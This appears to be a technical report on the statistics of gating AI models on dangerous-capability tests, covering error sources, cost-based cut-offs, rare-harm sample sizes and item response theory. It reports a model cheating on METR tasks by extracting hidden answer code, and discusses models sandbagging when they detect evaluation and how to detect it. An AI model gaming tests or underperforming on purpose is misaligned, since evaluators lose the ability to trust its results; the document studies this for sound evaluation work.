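Suppose the shared error in the running example, perhaps from the choice of prompt, has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the independent error has a standard deviation of 4 points. Variances add, so the total error of one run has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5 points. The table compares this case with one in which the total is the same but all of the error is independent.

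| Runs | Total error with 3 points shared | Total error if none is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Averaging ten runs reduces the total error only from 5.0 points to about 3.3, and another ninety runs reduce it by less than a third of a point. The developer cannot find the lower limit on the error from the scores alone, because repeated runs differ only in the independent part of the error. The scores will agree closely with one another while their average remains off by the same few points.

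This can reverse a decision based on belief. Suppose that ten runs average 13, and that scores are normally distributed around 10 for an acceptable model and 20 for a dangerous one, with the errors above for both. A developer who believed that all the error was independent would calculate a 0.03 per cent probability that the model is dangerous, and deploy it. If 3 points of the error are shared, the correct probability is 13 per cent, and the developer should hold the model back because the limit is about 9 per cent. Even with unlimited runs averaging 13, the probability would be 9.8 per cent, still above the limit. A belief-based rule therefore gains from the record only to the extent that the developer has judged the shared error correctly.

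### Which extra measurements would help?

Runs share error only because something stayed the same between them, such as the prompt, grader or tools. If the developer varies one of these, the error from that source becomes independent between runs and starts to average out. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others set out in 1972, replaces the single error term of classical test theory with a separate variance for each source, so the developer can use it to judge which of these changes is worth making.

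Take a test with *t* tasks and *g* graders, in which every grader marks every task. If the purpose is to rank models, the error variance is

ranking error = V(model × task)/*t* + V(model × grader)/*g* + V(remainder)/*tg*

V(model × task) is the variance caused by particular models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, for instance because a model has memorised an answer. V(model × grader) is the variance caused by graders favouring particular models. An evaluator first estimates these variances in a generalizability study, then uses them in a decision study to predict the error of a planned test. If most of the error comes from V(model × grader), adding tasks will hardly reduce it.

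A cut-off is harder to support than a ranking. A lenient grader may raise every model's score equally and leave their order unchanged, but the same leniency can push a model over a cut-off of 14. The error that matters to a gate therefore has extra terms:

error in the level of the score = ranking error + V(task)/*t* + V(grader)/*g* + V(task × grader)/*tg*

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 22 benchmarks for AI agents, using 30,859 attempts at tasks. They studied the effect of the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and turns its outputs into actions. Nine of the benchmarks ranked combinations of model and scaffold with reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99, but the reliabilities fell to between 0.15 and 0.84 when the same benchmarks were used to rank the underlying models. On every benchmark, the scores themselves were substantially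 less reliable than the rankings, and they noted that this matters for capability thresholds.

More tasks would not have closed the gap. Hardy and colleagues prove that, with the number of scaffolds fixed, reliability approaches a ceiling as the number of tasks grows:

ceiling = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/number of scaffolds)

On their data, even adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

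These estimates are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, the authors estimate a reliability of 0.15 for the agreement between rankings under two different scaffolds, with a 95 per cent interval from nearly 0 to 0.58. The data also come from ordinary agent benchmarks, not from tests for dangerous capabilities. The ceiling follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on these particular numbers.

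In the running example, suppose the 3 points of shared error all come from the choice of scaffold. Ten runs with one scaffold leave a total error of 3.3 points. Five runs with each of two scaffolds leave √(9/2 + 16/10), or about 2.5 points, which is lower than any number of runs with one scaffold can achieve. This works only if the scaffolds' errors are independent. The same condition applies to graders, and two graders built on the same AI model may well be lenient about the same answers.

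A developer also has to decide whether it is measuring the model alone or the model with a particular scaffold. If users can reach the model only through a product with a fixed scaffold, the developer can test that product and treat the scaffold's effect as part of the result. If users will build their own scaffolds, it needs to measure the model itself, but an average over scaffolds may understate the danger because an attacker can look for the one that works best.

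### When the scoring rule outweighs the sample

Evaluators must also decide what counts as success. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

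METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. This interval was so wide because no data remained for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

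Counting cheating as success instead of failure multiplied the estimate by at least 24, while the top of the confidence interval under the standard method was only eight times the bottom. A confidence interval is calculated under one scoring rule, so it leaves out uncertainty about which rule to use. A gate with a cut-off anywhere from 12 to 70 hours would have passed GPT‑5.6 Sol under METR's standard method and blocked it under both alternatives.

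METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It interpreted them alongside other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

Marking a cheated attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and marking it as a success assumes that it could. The right choice also depends on the danger being tested. Stealing the answer is no evidence of skill in a test of long software projects, but in a test of hacking ability, finding and exploiting a fault in the environment may be the skill that the developer is worried about, and METR's standard rule would lower the score for it. To find out whether the model can solve the tasks honestly, the evaluators would have to close the loopholes before giving it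 the tasks again, since otherwise it could cheat again.

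## How often does a single cut-off get the decision wrong?

If the evaluators have settled the scoring rule, the grader makes no mistakes and the tasks are independent, chance is the only source of error in the running example, and the binomial distribution gives the error rates exactly. A dangerous model solves 20 of the 100 tasks on average, but has an 8.0 per cent chance of solving 14 or fewer and being deployed. An acceptable model solves 10 on average, but has a 7.3 per cent chance of solving 15 or more and being blocked.

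The two rates are nearly equal because a cut-off of 14 treats the two mistakes as equally bad. But in the example a false pass costs 10 and a false block costs 1. Half the models are of each type, so

expected loss = ½ × 10 × 0.080 + ½ × 1 × 0.073 ≈ 0.44

A developer that never deployed a model would lose 0.50 on average, because it would block every acceptable one. The test is therefore hardly worth running with a cut-off of 14.

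### Setting the cut-off from the costs

These costs put the limit for deployment at odds of danger of 1 to 10. Putting the example's formula for the odds into this condition and taking logarithms gives

highest passing score = (*n* × ln(9/8) − ln(*L* × prior odds)) / ln(9/4)

With 100 tasks, *L* = 10 and even prior odds, this comes to 11.7, so the best cut-off is 11. The odds that a model is dangerous are about 1 to 17 if it scores 11 and about 1 to 8 if it scores 12.

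| Deploy at or below | Dangerous models deployed | Acceptable models blocked | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 67.9% | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 41.7% | 0.24 |
| 11 | 1.3% | 29.7% | 0.21 |
| 12 | 2.5% | 19.8% | 0.23 |
| 13 | 4.7% | 12.4% | 0.30 |
| 14 | 8.0% | 7.3% | 0.44 |

Lowering the cut-off from 14 to 11 halves the expected loss, even though it doubles the share of wrong decisions, from 7.7 to 15.5 per cent. Nearly all the wrong decisions at the cut-off of 11 are false blocks, each of which adds little to the expected loss.

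A cut-off of 14 is too high. A model that scores exactly 14 has a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the developer's limit of about 9 per cent has to apply to the worst score that still passes, so the developer would do better to hold that model. The mistake is easy to miss because only 8 per cent of all the models that pass are dangerous, but that average includes many models with very low scores.

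The prior matters as much as the relative severity of the two errors, because the formula uses only their product. If the severity stayed the same but about one model in ten were dangerous instead of one in two, the right cut-off would be 14. If the prior stayed even and a false pass were 100 times as bad as a false block, the cut-off would fall to 8, and the gate would block two thirds of acceptable models. Readers therefore can't tell why a developer chose its cut-off unless it also publishes its prior and how bad it considers each error.

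### When one cut-off is enough

In the running example, the odds of danger always rise with the score, a condition statisticians call a monotone likelihood ratio. When this condition holds, no other rule based on the same score has a lower expected loss than the best single cut-off.

The condition fails if some dangerous models do badly on purpose. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. Suppose that one dangerous model in 20 does this and solves only 1 per cent of the tasks. A dangerous model would then be about 60 times as likely as an acceptable one to score 1, because acceptable models hardly ever score that low. The best rule would have two cut-offs, with the developer deploying models that score from 4 to 11 and holding those that score lower or higher.

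*Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the more common view that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is "probably safe", while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. This is reasonable if the test is easier than the real task and the model is trying to pass. A developer who doubts that the model is trying needs evidence other than the score to check.

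### Accuracy, consistency and borderline models

Psychometricians use two standard measures for tests that sort people into passes and fails. Classification accuracy is the probability that the result matches the person's true category. Classification consistency is the probability that two equivalent tests give the same person the same result. In the running example, a cut-off of 14 has an accuracy of 92 per cent and a consistency of 86 per cent, so about one in seven pairs of runs on the same model would lead to different decisions.

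Neither accuracy nor consistency is a good guide to where the cut-off should be. Moving it from 14 to 11 lowers accuracy to 85 per cent and consistency to 78 per cent, but halves the expected loss. Consistency also does not reflect shared error, since a gate that blocks every model because of a lenient grader is perfectly consistent.

Accuracy depends on how many models lie close to the cut-off. Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, works out the consequences of low reliability for test-takers whose abilities follow a bell curve. The probability that the test puts someone on the correct side of the average is

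½ + arcsin(√reliability) / π

The suite in the running example has a reliability of about 0.67, for which this formula gives 80 per cent. The gate's accuracy is higher, at 92 per cent, because the example has no borderline models. Every true score is either 10 or 20, whereas a bell curve puts most test-takers near the middle. Baker also derives the probability that two tests rank a pair of people in the same order, which is only 73 per cent when both tests have a reliability of 0.67.

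Real models probably have true success rates between 10 and 20 per cent. A model with a true rate of 15 per cent would pass a cut-off of 14 about 46 per cent of the time, so the cut-off would do little better than a coin toss. A model with a true rate of 25 per cent would pass 0.5 per cent of the time. A developer whose models improve gradually will at some point test one close to the cut-off, where the error rate will be far higher than average.

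Picking out a small dangerous minority is harder still. By Baker's formula, a test with a reliability of 0.67 would place only about half of the true top 5 per cent in the top 5 per cent of scores. With a reliability of 0.9, the minimum Baker recommends, it would place about three quarters of them there.

### Guard bands and safety buffers

Engineers who inspect manufactured parts allow for measurement error with a guard band, a margin that makes the acceptance limit stricter than the real limit. The margin is usually a multiple of the standard error, chosen to give a particular false pass rate.

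In the running example, a dangerous model averages 20 with a standard error of 4. For a false pass rate of 5 per cent, the margin is 1.645 × 4, or 6.6 points, which puts the cut-off at 13. For 1 per cent, the margin is 9.3 points and the cut-off is 10, which blocks 42 per cent of acceptable models. Because a guard band is based on an error rate that someone has chosen, it may be stricter or looser than the consequences of wrong decisions justify.

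The margin also has to cover error shared between runs. If the shared error is 3 points, as in the earlier example, the total error is 5 points and the margin for a 5 per cent false pass rate rises to 8.2 points, which lowers the cut-off to 11. Without shared error, a suite of 400 tasks would need a margin of 3.3 points, and the cut-off would block almost no acceptable models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) contained a buffer of this kind, measured in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that a model would have taken to train without improvements in technique. Anthropic planned to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed for the tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the level of concern. The effective compute of a model just below the trigger could therefore grow fourfold before the next scheduled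 test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. Only this remaining margin could cover errors in the tests and any training that continued during testing.

Anthropic's buffer covered measurement error and also growth between tests, which an engineer's guard band normally does not cover. To set the buffer correctly, staff had to know how much more compute would take a model from the trigger to the dangerous level. If a test triggered and they found that the buffer was actually more than sixfold, the policy required them to build new evaluations.

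In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer and asked staff to estimate informally how further training would affect the results. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed. That is a good reason to distrust the figure of six, but a margin was still needed, and an informal estimate is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed buffer.

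### Two thresholds and a request for more data

A developer can also postpone the decision when the score is too imprecise. *EnterpriseVal*, the framework with a strict and a loose threshold for each measure, bases its decision on the less favourable end of the confidence interval instead of the score. If the interval spans both thresholds, its algorithm rejects the system for now and flags the measure as needing more samples.

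Suppose the developer in the running example sets the strict threshold at a success rate of 10 per cent and the loose one at 20 per cent, and calculates 95 per cent intervals with the Wilson method, which works well for low rates. One run then gives the following results.

| Score | Result | Acceptable models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | deploy | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 5–12 | deploy with restrictions | 78% | 3% |
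| 13–15 | collect more samples | 16% | 10% |
| 16 or more | hold | 4% | 87% |

The rule sends models that score near the old cut-off of 14, where errors are most common, for further testing. It is also cautious enough that an acceptable model almost never gets an unrestricted release, because the model's true rate is exactly at the strict threshold and a single run can't show that it is lower.

*EnterpriseVal* gives a formula for the number of samples needed to tell the two thresholds apart:

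*n* ≥ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / gap²

For thresholds 5 points apart and a rate near 85 per cent, this gives a sample size of 196. But the resulting interval extends 5 points on each side of the score, so it is 10 points wide and can still span both thresholds. Making the interval narrower than the gap between them takes four times as many samples, about 784.

In the framework's pilot at a bank, Google's Gemini 2.5 scored exactly 80 per cent on one measure. The strict threshold required more than 80, so the model qualified only for conditional use. The bank had not recorded sample sizes or intervals, and the framework's designers concede that the distinction is meaningless without them.

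They also warn that rejections become more common as the number of measures grows, because a system has to pass all of them. If the developer in the running example used ten independent suites, each with a cut-off of 14, at least one would block an acceptable model 53 per cent of the time.

### What a clean result is worth

The rates in the running example, 10 and 20 per cent, are far apart and easy to observe, but some harms are much rarer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model would produce one harmful output a day on average, but an ordinary test would almost certainly find none.

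How much should a clean result reassure the developer? If a dangerous model does harm with probability *p*₁ on each trial, the probability that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*₁)ⁿ. For an acceptable model that does harm with probability *p*₀, it is (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives

likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

If the model in the running example solved none of the 100 tasks, this ratio would be about 1 to 130,000. That would be overwhelming evidence that the model is acceptable, provided it was trying to solve them. For small rates, the ratio is close to *e*^(−*n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)), so if both rates are ten times smaller, the developer needs about ten times as many trials to get the same strength of evidence.

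To find how many trials a decision requires, the developer sets the ratio equal to 1/(*L* × prior odds) and solves for *n*. Kaur does this assuming that an acceptable model does harm half as often as a dangerous one. The table's columns give the dangerous model's rate of harm.

| Effect of a clean result on the odds of danger | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
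| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

With the costs and prior of the running example, the odds that a model is dangerous have to fall tenfold to justify deploying it. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that if dangerous models do harm once in 100 prompts. If they do harm only once in 1,000 prompts, even the largest of the eight suites Kaur examined, with 2,100 prompts, is too small.

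Comparing two versions of a model takes more data than judging one. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a mitigation has halved a 1 per cent harm rate.

Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent trials, and concludes that below a certain harm rate no feasible benchmark can provide the required evidence. That rate is about 1 in 72,000 if the evidence only has to halve the odds, and about 1 in 22,000 if it has to reduce them tenfold, as in the running example. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of weapons risk is this rare, only that current evidence doesn't rule it out. If a risk is this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

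The mathematics is sound, but the ceiling of 100,000 trials is an assumption about budgets. Angell and colleagues drew more than three million responses from each of five small models in one study. The ceiling is more realistic when every trial is a long task or needs an expert to grade it. The assumption about acceptable models matters less, because the required number of trials would only halve if those models never did harm.

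### What a single failure adds

Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. With 520 prompts, this happens when the dangerous model's harm rate is above about 0.13 per cent. But above about 0.27 per cent, one harmful output in 520 is itself evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would usually have produced more. A single harmful output points to danger, and a clean result points more strongly to safety, only when the rate is between those two figures.

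This reasoning concerns how often a model does harm. If the question is whether it can do something at all, one reproducible success is nearly conclusive, but a test with no successes is weak evidence of inability if even a capable model would rarely succeed. A low success rate alone should not reassure a developer worried about a cyberattack that needs to succeed only once.

### Better tests instead of more trials

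A test can also provide more evidence by separating dangerous from acceptable models more sharply. Kaur imagines a team of experts whose campaign of attacks succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. With a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to match that. In the running example, one failed campaign would leave the odds at 1 to 9, just above the limit of 1 to 10, and a second independent failure would lower them to 1 to 81.

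If the campaign had a high success rate against dangerous models but also succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable ones, five failures would be weaker evidence than one failure of the better campaign. These figures are illustrative. To obtain real ones, a developer has to run the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability and on one known to be acceptable. It also has to count each campaign as one trial, because the experts choose each prompt based on the previous answers.

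Published results often omit the data needed for any of these calculations. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Treating each prompt as a trial, Kaur calculates a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response is therefore unknown, although it is more relevant because users receive individual responses. In a preliminary review of nine company documents, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outputs and trials.

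Even complete figures would apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

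### Claiming that a capability is absent

Developers often want to claim more than that the odds have fallen. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat "the model cannot do this" as a claim that its success rate is below a stated safety threshold. They use a one-sided hypothesis test to work out how many successes in how many trials would justify that claim. The test limits how often a model at or above the threshold is wrongly judged incapable, and it doesn't require a prior or a judgment of how bad each kind of error would be.

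If the threshold is 1 per cent and the permitted error is 5 per cent, a model can pass after 299 trials without a success, because a model with a 1 per cent success rate would produce that result less than 5 per cent of the time. But a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, well below the threshold, has a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials and so failing the test. A developer that wants safe models to pass more reliably needs a larger sample and a rule that allows a few successes.

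In the running example, the same kind of test would check whether the success rate is below 20 per cent. At the 5 per cent level, a model passes if it scores 13 or less, the same cut-off as under the corresponding guard band. The expected loss is 0.30, compared with 0.21 for the cut-off based on costs.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide corrections for making several such claims at once. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of claims. For ten capabilities, each with a threshold of 1 per cent, it raises the number of clean trials needed per capability from 299 to 528. They report that a version based on the sequential probability ratio test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

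They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered. The samples were too small to support the claims reliably at the thresholds those claims implied. This is consistent with Kaur's calculations, although Kaur worked from assumed harm rates rather than from the policies that accompanied the results.

Even with a large enough sample, evaluators still have to get the model to show what it can do, which is called elicitation. A statistical upper bound covers the model only under the prompts, tools and effort that they used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists upper bounds on capability among the things evaluations cannot establish, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given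 harmful capability.

### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues offer a way to measure some rare harms without waiting for them to occur naturally. They first showed how much a small sample can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them, and had another model judge the responses. When they took only each model's single most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 per cent, a difference of 10 percentage points between two models that had looked equally safe.

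Their method, importance sampling, draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference. To build it, they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to its activity while it writes. They can also blend the two versions, or switch back to the original after the first few words, to keep the unsafe version close to the model they want to measure. The estimate for a given request is

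estimated harm rate = average of *h* × P(response from original) / P(response from unsafe version)

where *h* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10 per cent of the time, and that each of these answers is 1,000 times less likely from the original. In 500 samples, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer, so the estimated rate is 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would usually produce no harmful answers at all.

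On their benchmarks, the estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from ordinary sampling. If the same held for Kaur's problem, the 460,514 trials needed for a tenfold reduction at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would fall to between about 23,000 and 46,000, well within the supposed ceiling. Kaur allows for this, since the limit applies to passive trials and a more efficient way of eliciting harm could change it.

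Angell and colleagues measured how often a model gives a harmful answer to a known request, but a developer may not know which requests are dangerous. They found that even innocent rewording could change how often a request got a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They used extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case rates for unseen requests from the rates they had measured, with some success. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm rates much below 1 in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity and output probabilities, which a developer has but an outside evaluator may not.

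The estimate of the harm rate also depends on an accurate grader, because it measures how often the grader would label a response harmful. If the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the grader wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, the estimate will settle at about 11 in 10,000, however many samples the developer takes.

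## What do item-level test models add to a total score?

The cut-offs in the running example apply to the number of tasks a model solves, regardless of which ones. This loses no information in the example, because all 100 tasks are equally hard and equally good at distinguishing dangerous models from acceptable ones. But some real tasks are so easy that every model solves them, and others depend on luck or have a wrong answer key. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for exams, estimates the properties of each task (an "item") and uses them to interpret the answers.

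### Difficulty and discrimination

The usual version for AI models is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. It gives the probability that a model solves a task as

P = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's latent ability. The task's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of solving it. The task's discrimination, *a*, is how steeply that chance rises with ability around *b*. If *a* is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88 per cent of the time and a model one unit below succeeds 12 per cent. If *a* is 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 per cent.

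Suppose a short test has two sharp tasks with a discrimination of 2 and two blunt ones with a discrimination of 0.5, all with a difficulty of 0. Acceptable models have an ability of −1 and dangerous models an ability of 1. Solving a sharp task multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by *e*², about 7.4, while solving a blunt one multiplies them by only 1.6. Failing a task divides the odds by the same factor.

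| Sharp tasks | Blunt tasks | Total | Odds of danger, from an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| both solved | both failed | 2 | 20 to 1 |
| both failed | both solved | 2 | 1 to 20 |

A developer with a limit of 1 to 10 should hold the first model and deploy the second, although they have the same total.

The effect can be just as large in a long test. Suppose that half the tasks in the running example are useless, because both types of model solve 15 per cent of them. Acceptable models solve 5 per cent of the useful half and dangerous models solve 25 per cent, so the average totals are still 10 and 20. A model that scores 14 is almost certainly dangerous if ten of the tasks it solved were useful, but has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous if four were. A gate that counts only the useful tasks, with its cut-off at 5, has an expected loss of 0.05, compared with about 0.21 for the best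 gate on the total.

If two AI models take the same test, the 2PL's estimate of each one's ability depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the tasks it solved, not on how difficult those tasks were. In the Rasch model, where all discriminations are equal, the total score contains all the test's information about ability, so an AI model that solved the ten hardest tasks gets the same estimate as one that solved the ten easiest. Difficulty does affect the comparison when AI models take different tasks, since ten successes on a hard set imply more ability than ten on an easy set.

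### Precision near the cut-off

The 2PL can also predict how precise a test will be. A task's Fisher information, which measures how much its result narrows down the ability, is

information = *a*² × P × (1 − P)

The information a task provides about a model's ability is highest when that ability equals the task's difficulty, and it increases with the square of the task's discrimination. A test's information is the sum of the information from its tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of that sum.

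The table compares two tests of 25 tasks, all with a discrimination of 2. In one test, every task's difficulty is at the cut-off. In the other, the difficulties are evenly spaced from three units below the cut-off to three units above.

| Model's distance from the cut-off | Standard error, tasks at the cut-off | Standard error, tasks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
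| 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The first test measures models far from the cut-off poorly, but this hardly matters for a deployment decision. The developer only needs to know which side of the cut-off a model is on, and the test will rarely place a distant model on the wrong side. For a model at the cut-off, the spread-out test would need about three times as many tasks to match the first test's precision.

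By this standard, the tasks in the running example are too hard, because even a dangerous model fails 80 per cent of them. If the tasks had the same discrimination but were easier, so that acceptable models solved 40 per cent and dangerous ones 60 per cent, the expected loss with the best cut-off would fall from 0.21 to 0.06. But the easier tasks would have to measure the same ability. A quiz on basic biology might separate the models well without showing whether either could help make a weapon.

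### Tests that adapt and tests that stop

In computerised adaptive testing, the computer chooses each question based on the previous answers. It starts with a rough estimate of ability, asks the most informative question for someone at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites a reading test for people that reached a reliability of 0.9 with 75 adaptively chosen questions, compared with 125 randomly chosen ones.

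An ordinary adaptive test keeps measuring the examinee's ability more precisely, even after it is clear that they will pass. Computerised mastery testing instead stops once it can classify the examinee. The idea comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for quality control in 1947. Wald's method requires interchangeable items, but exam questions vary.

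*Using Bayesian Decision Theory to Design a Computerized Mastery Test* (Lewis and Sheehan, 1990) combined this idea with item response theory. In the system described in a patent by Lewis, Sheehan and colleagues, *Computerized mastery testing system*, examiners group questions into "testlets" that are as similar as possible in content, difficulty and discrimination. They choose the difficulty to separate people just above the cut-off from people just below it. After each testlet, the computer passes the examinee, fails them or gives them another testlet chosen at random.

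The choice depends on three losses that the organisation running the exam must set: passing someone who should fail, failing someone who should pass, and giving another testlet. The patent compares rules labelled 20/20/1, 40/20/1 and 100/20/1, apparently listing the losses in that order. The method uses these losses to calculate the scores at which to pass or fail someone at each stage. Early in the test, only extreme scores lead to a decision.

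The same reasoning applies in the running example if the developer gives the tasks in sets of 25. If a model solves none of the first 25, the probability that it is dangerous is 5 per cent, already below the limit of about 9 per cent. The expected loss from deploying it would be 0.50 (5 per cent of 10). Giving it 25 more tasks before deciding would lower the expected loss to 0.30, so the developer should continue unless the extra tasks cost more than 0.20. If the model had instead solved ten of the first 25, the probability of danger would be 99.4 per cent. The expected loss from holding it would be only 0.006, so more testing would be almost worthless.

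In a simulated professional certification exam, Lewis and Sheehan found that their method halved the average length of the test without making classification less accurate. The reduction came from shorter tests for people who were clearly above or below the cut-off, so a developer whose models were all close to it would see a smaller reduction.

The method assumes that testlets are equivalent and that ability stays the same during the test. Sheehan and Lewis (1990), in *Computerized Mastery Testing With Nonequivalent Testlets IRT NCARB*, proposed checking the first assumption by calculating the decision rule twice, once treating the testlets as equivalent and once allowing for their differences, and seeing how much the test's performance changes. The second assumption fails if the developer retrains the model between testlets.

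### How well do short tests work on AI models?

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used adaptive testing to follow six language models through their initial training. They estimated the properties of the questions in six public benchmarks from 102 other models' answers, then tested each of the six models at 61 to 94 points during training. They checked validity by using each result to predict the model's rank on a second benchmark of the same capability.

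With ten questions per benchmark, the average error in rank was 10.1 places for the adaptive test and 20.0 for a fixed selection. The best fixed selection, which had 143 questions, came close to the adaptive test, with an average error of 8.7 places to the adaptive test's 8.6, but the adaptive scores still fluctuated less than a third as much from one point in training to the next. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the smaller rank errors mainly to estimating ability instead of counting correct answers, and the steadier scores to choosing questions adaptively.

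Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the theory to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions, using answers from up to 192 models. In most of these benchmarks, a "correct" answer is a refusal, so a higher ability means a more cautious model. They used three quarters of the models to estimate the properties of the questions and tried short tests on the rest. On three of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen adaptively predicted the full score with 18 to 34 per cent less error than ten random questions.

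Any ten-question test would achieve the reported cost reduction of 97 to 99 per cent. Choosing the questions well reduces the error. If error falls with the square root of the number of questions, ten adaptive questions were as accurate as about 15 to 23 random ones. By 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

The most striking saving is on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, where Truong and colleagues report that about 31 of the 4,985 questions, chosen adaptively, were enough for a reliability of 0.95. Fifty random questions were not enough. That reliability still leaves a standard error of about 22 per cent of the standard deviation of ability among the tested models. An error of this size is small enough to separate very different models, but may be too large to show which side of a cut-off a nearby model falls on.

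Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, also studied a version of AIR-Bench, with 5,694 questions. Model rankings from six adaptively chosen questions had a correlation of 0.91 with rankings from the full test, compared with 0.73 for six random questions. With about 50 questions, random selection worked as well as adaptive selection. They explain that only a few questions distinguish sharply between models, so an adaptive test soon uses them up, while a larger random sample is likely to include some of them.

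The most relevant benchmark tested for dangerous capabilities is the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Adaptive selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with 78 of the 1,273 questions, against 0.86 for the same number of random questions. On another benchmark, SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive selection had not reached it with 3,000.

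All four studies measure how well a short test reproduces a ranking, a full score or an ability estimate. A developer applying a cut-off needs to know how often the short test would put a model on the wrong side of it, which cannot be worked out from the ranking alone. Even reproducing the full score would not be enough if the full benchmark measures danger poorly.

### Answers that don't fit

Item-level models can also help detect an AI model that underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). If an AI model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, its total score may look ordinary while its pattern of answers is very improbable. Psychometricians measure how improbable a pattern is with person-fit statistics, which they use to find cheating and careless answers.

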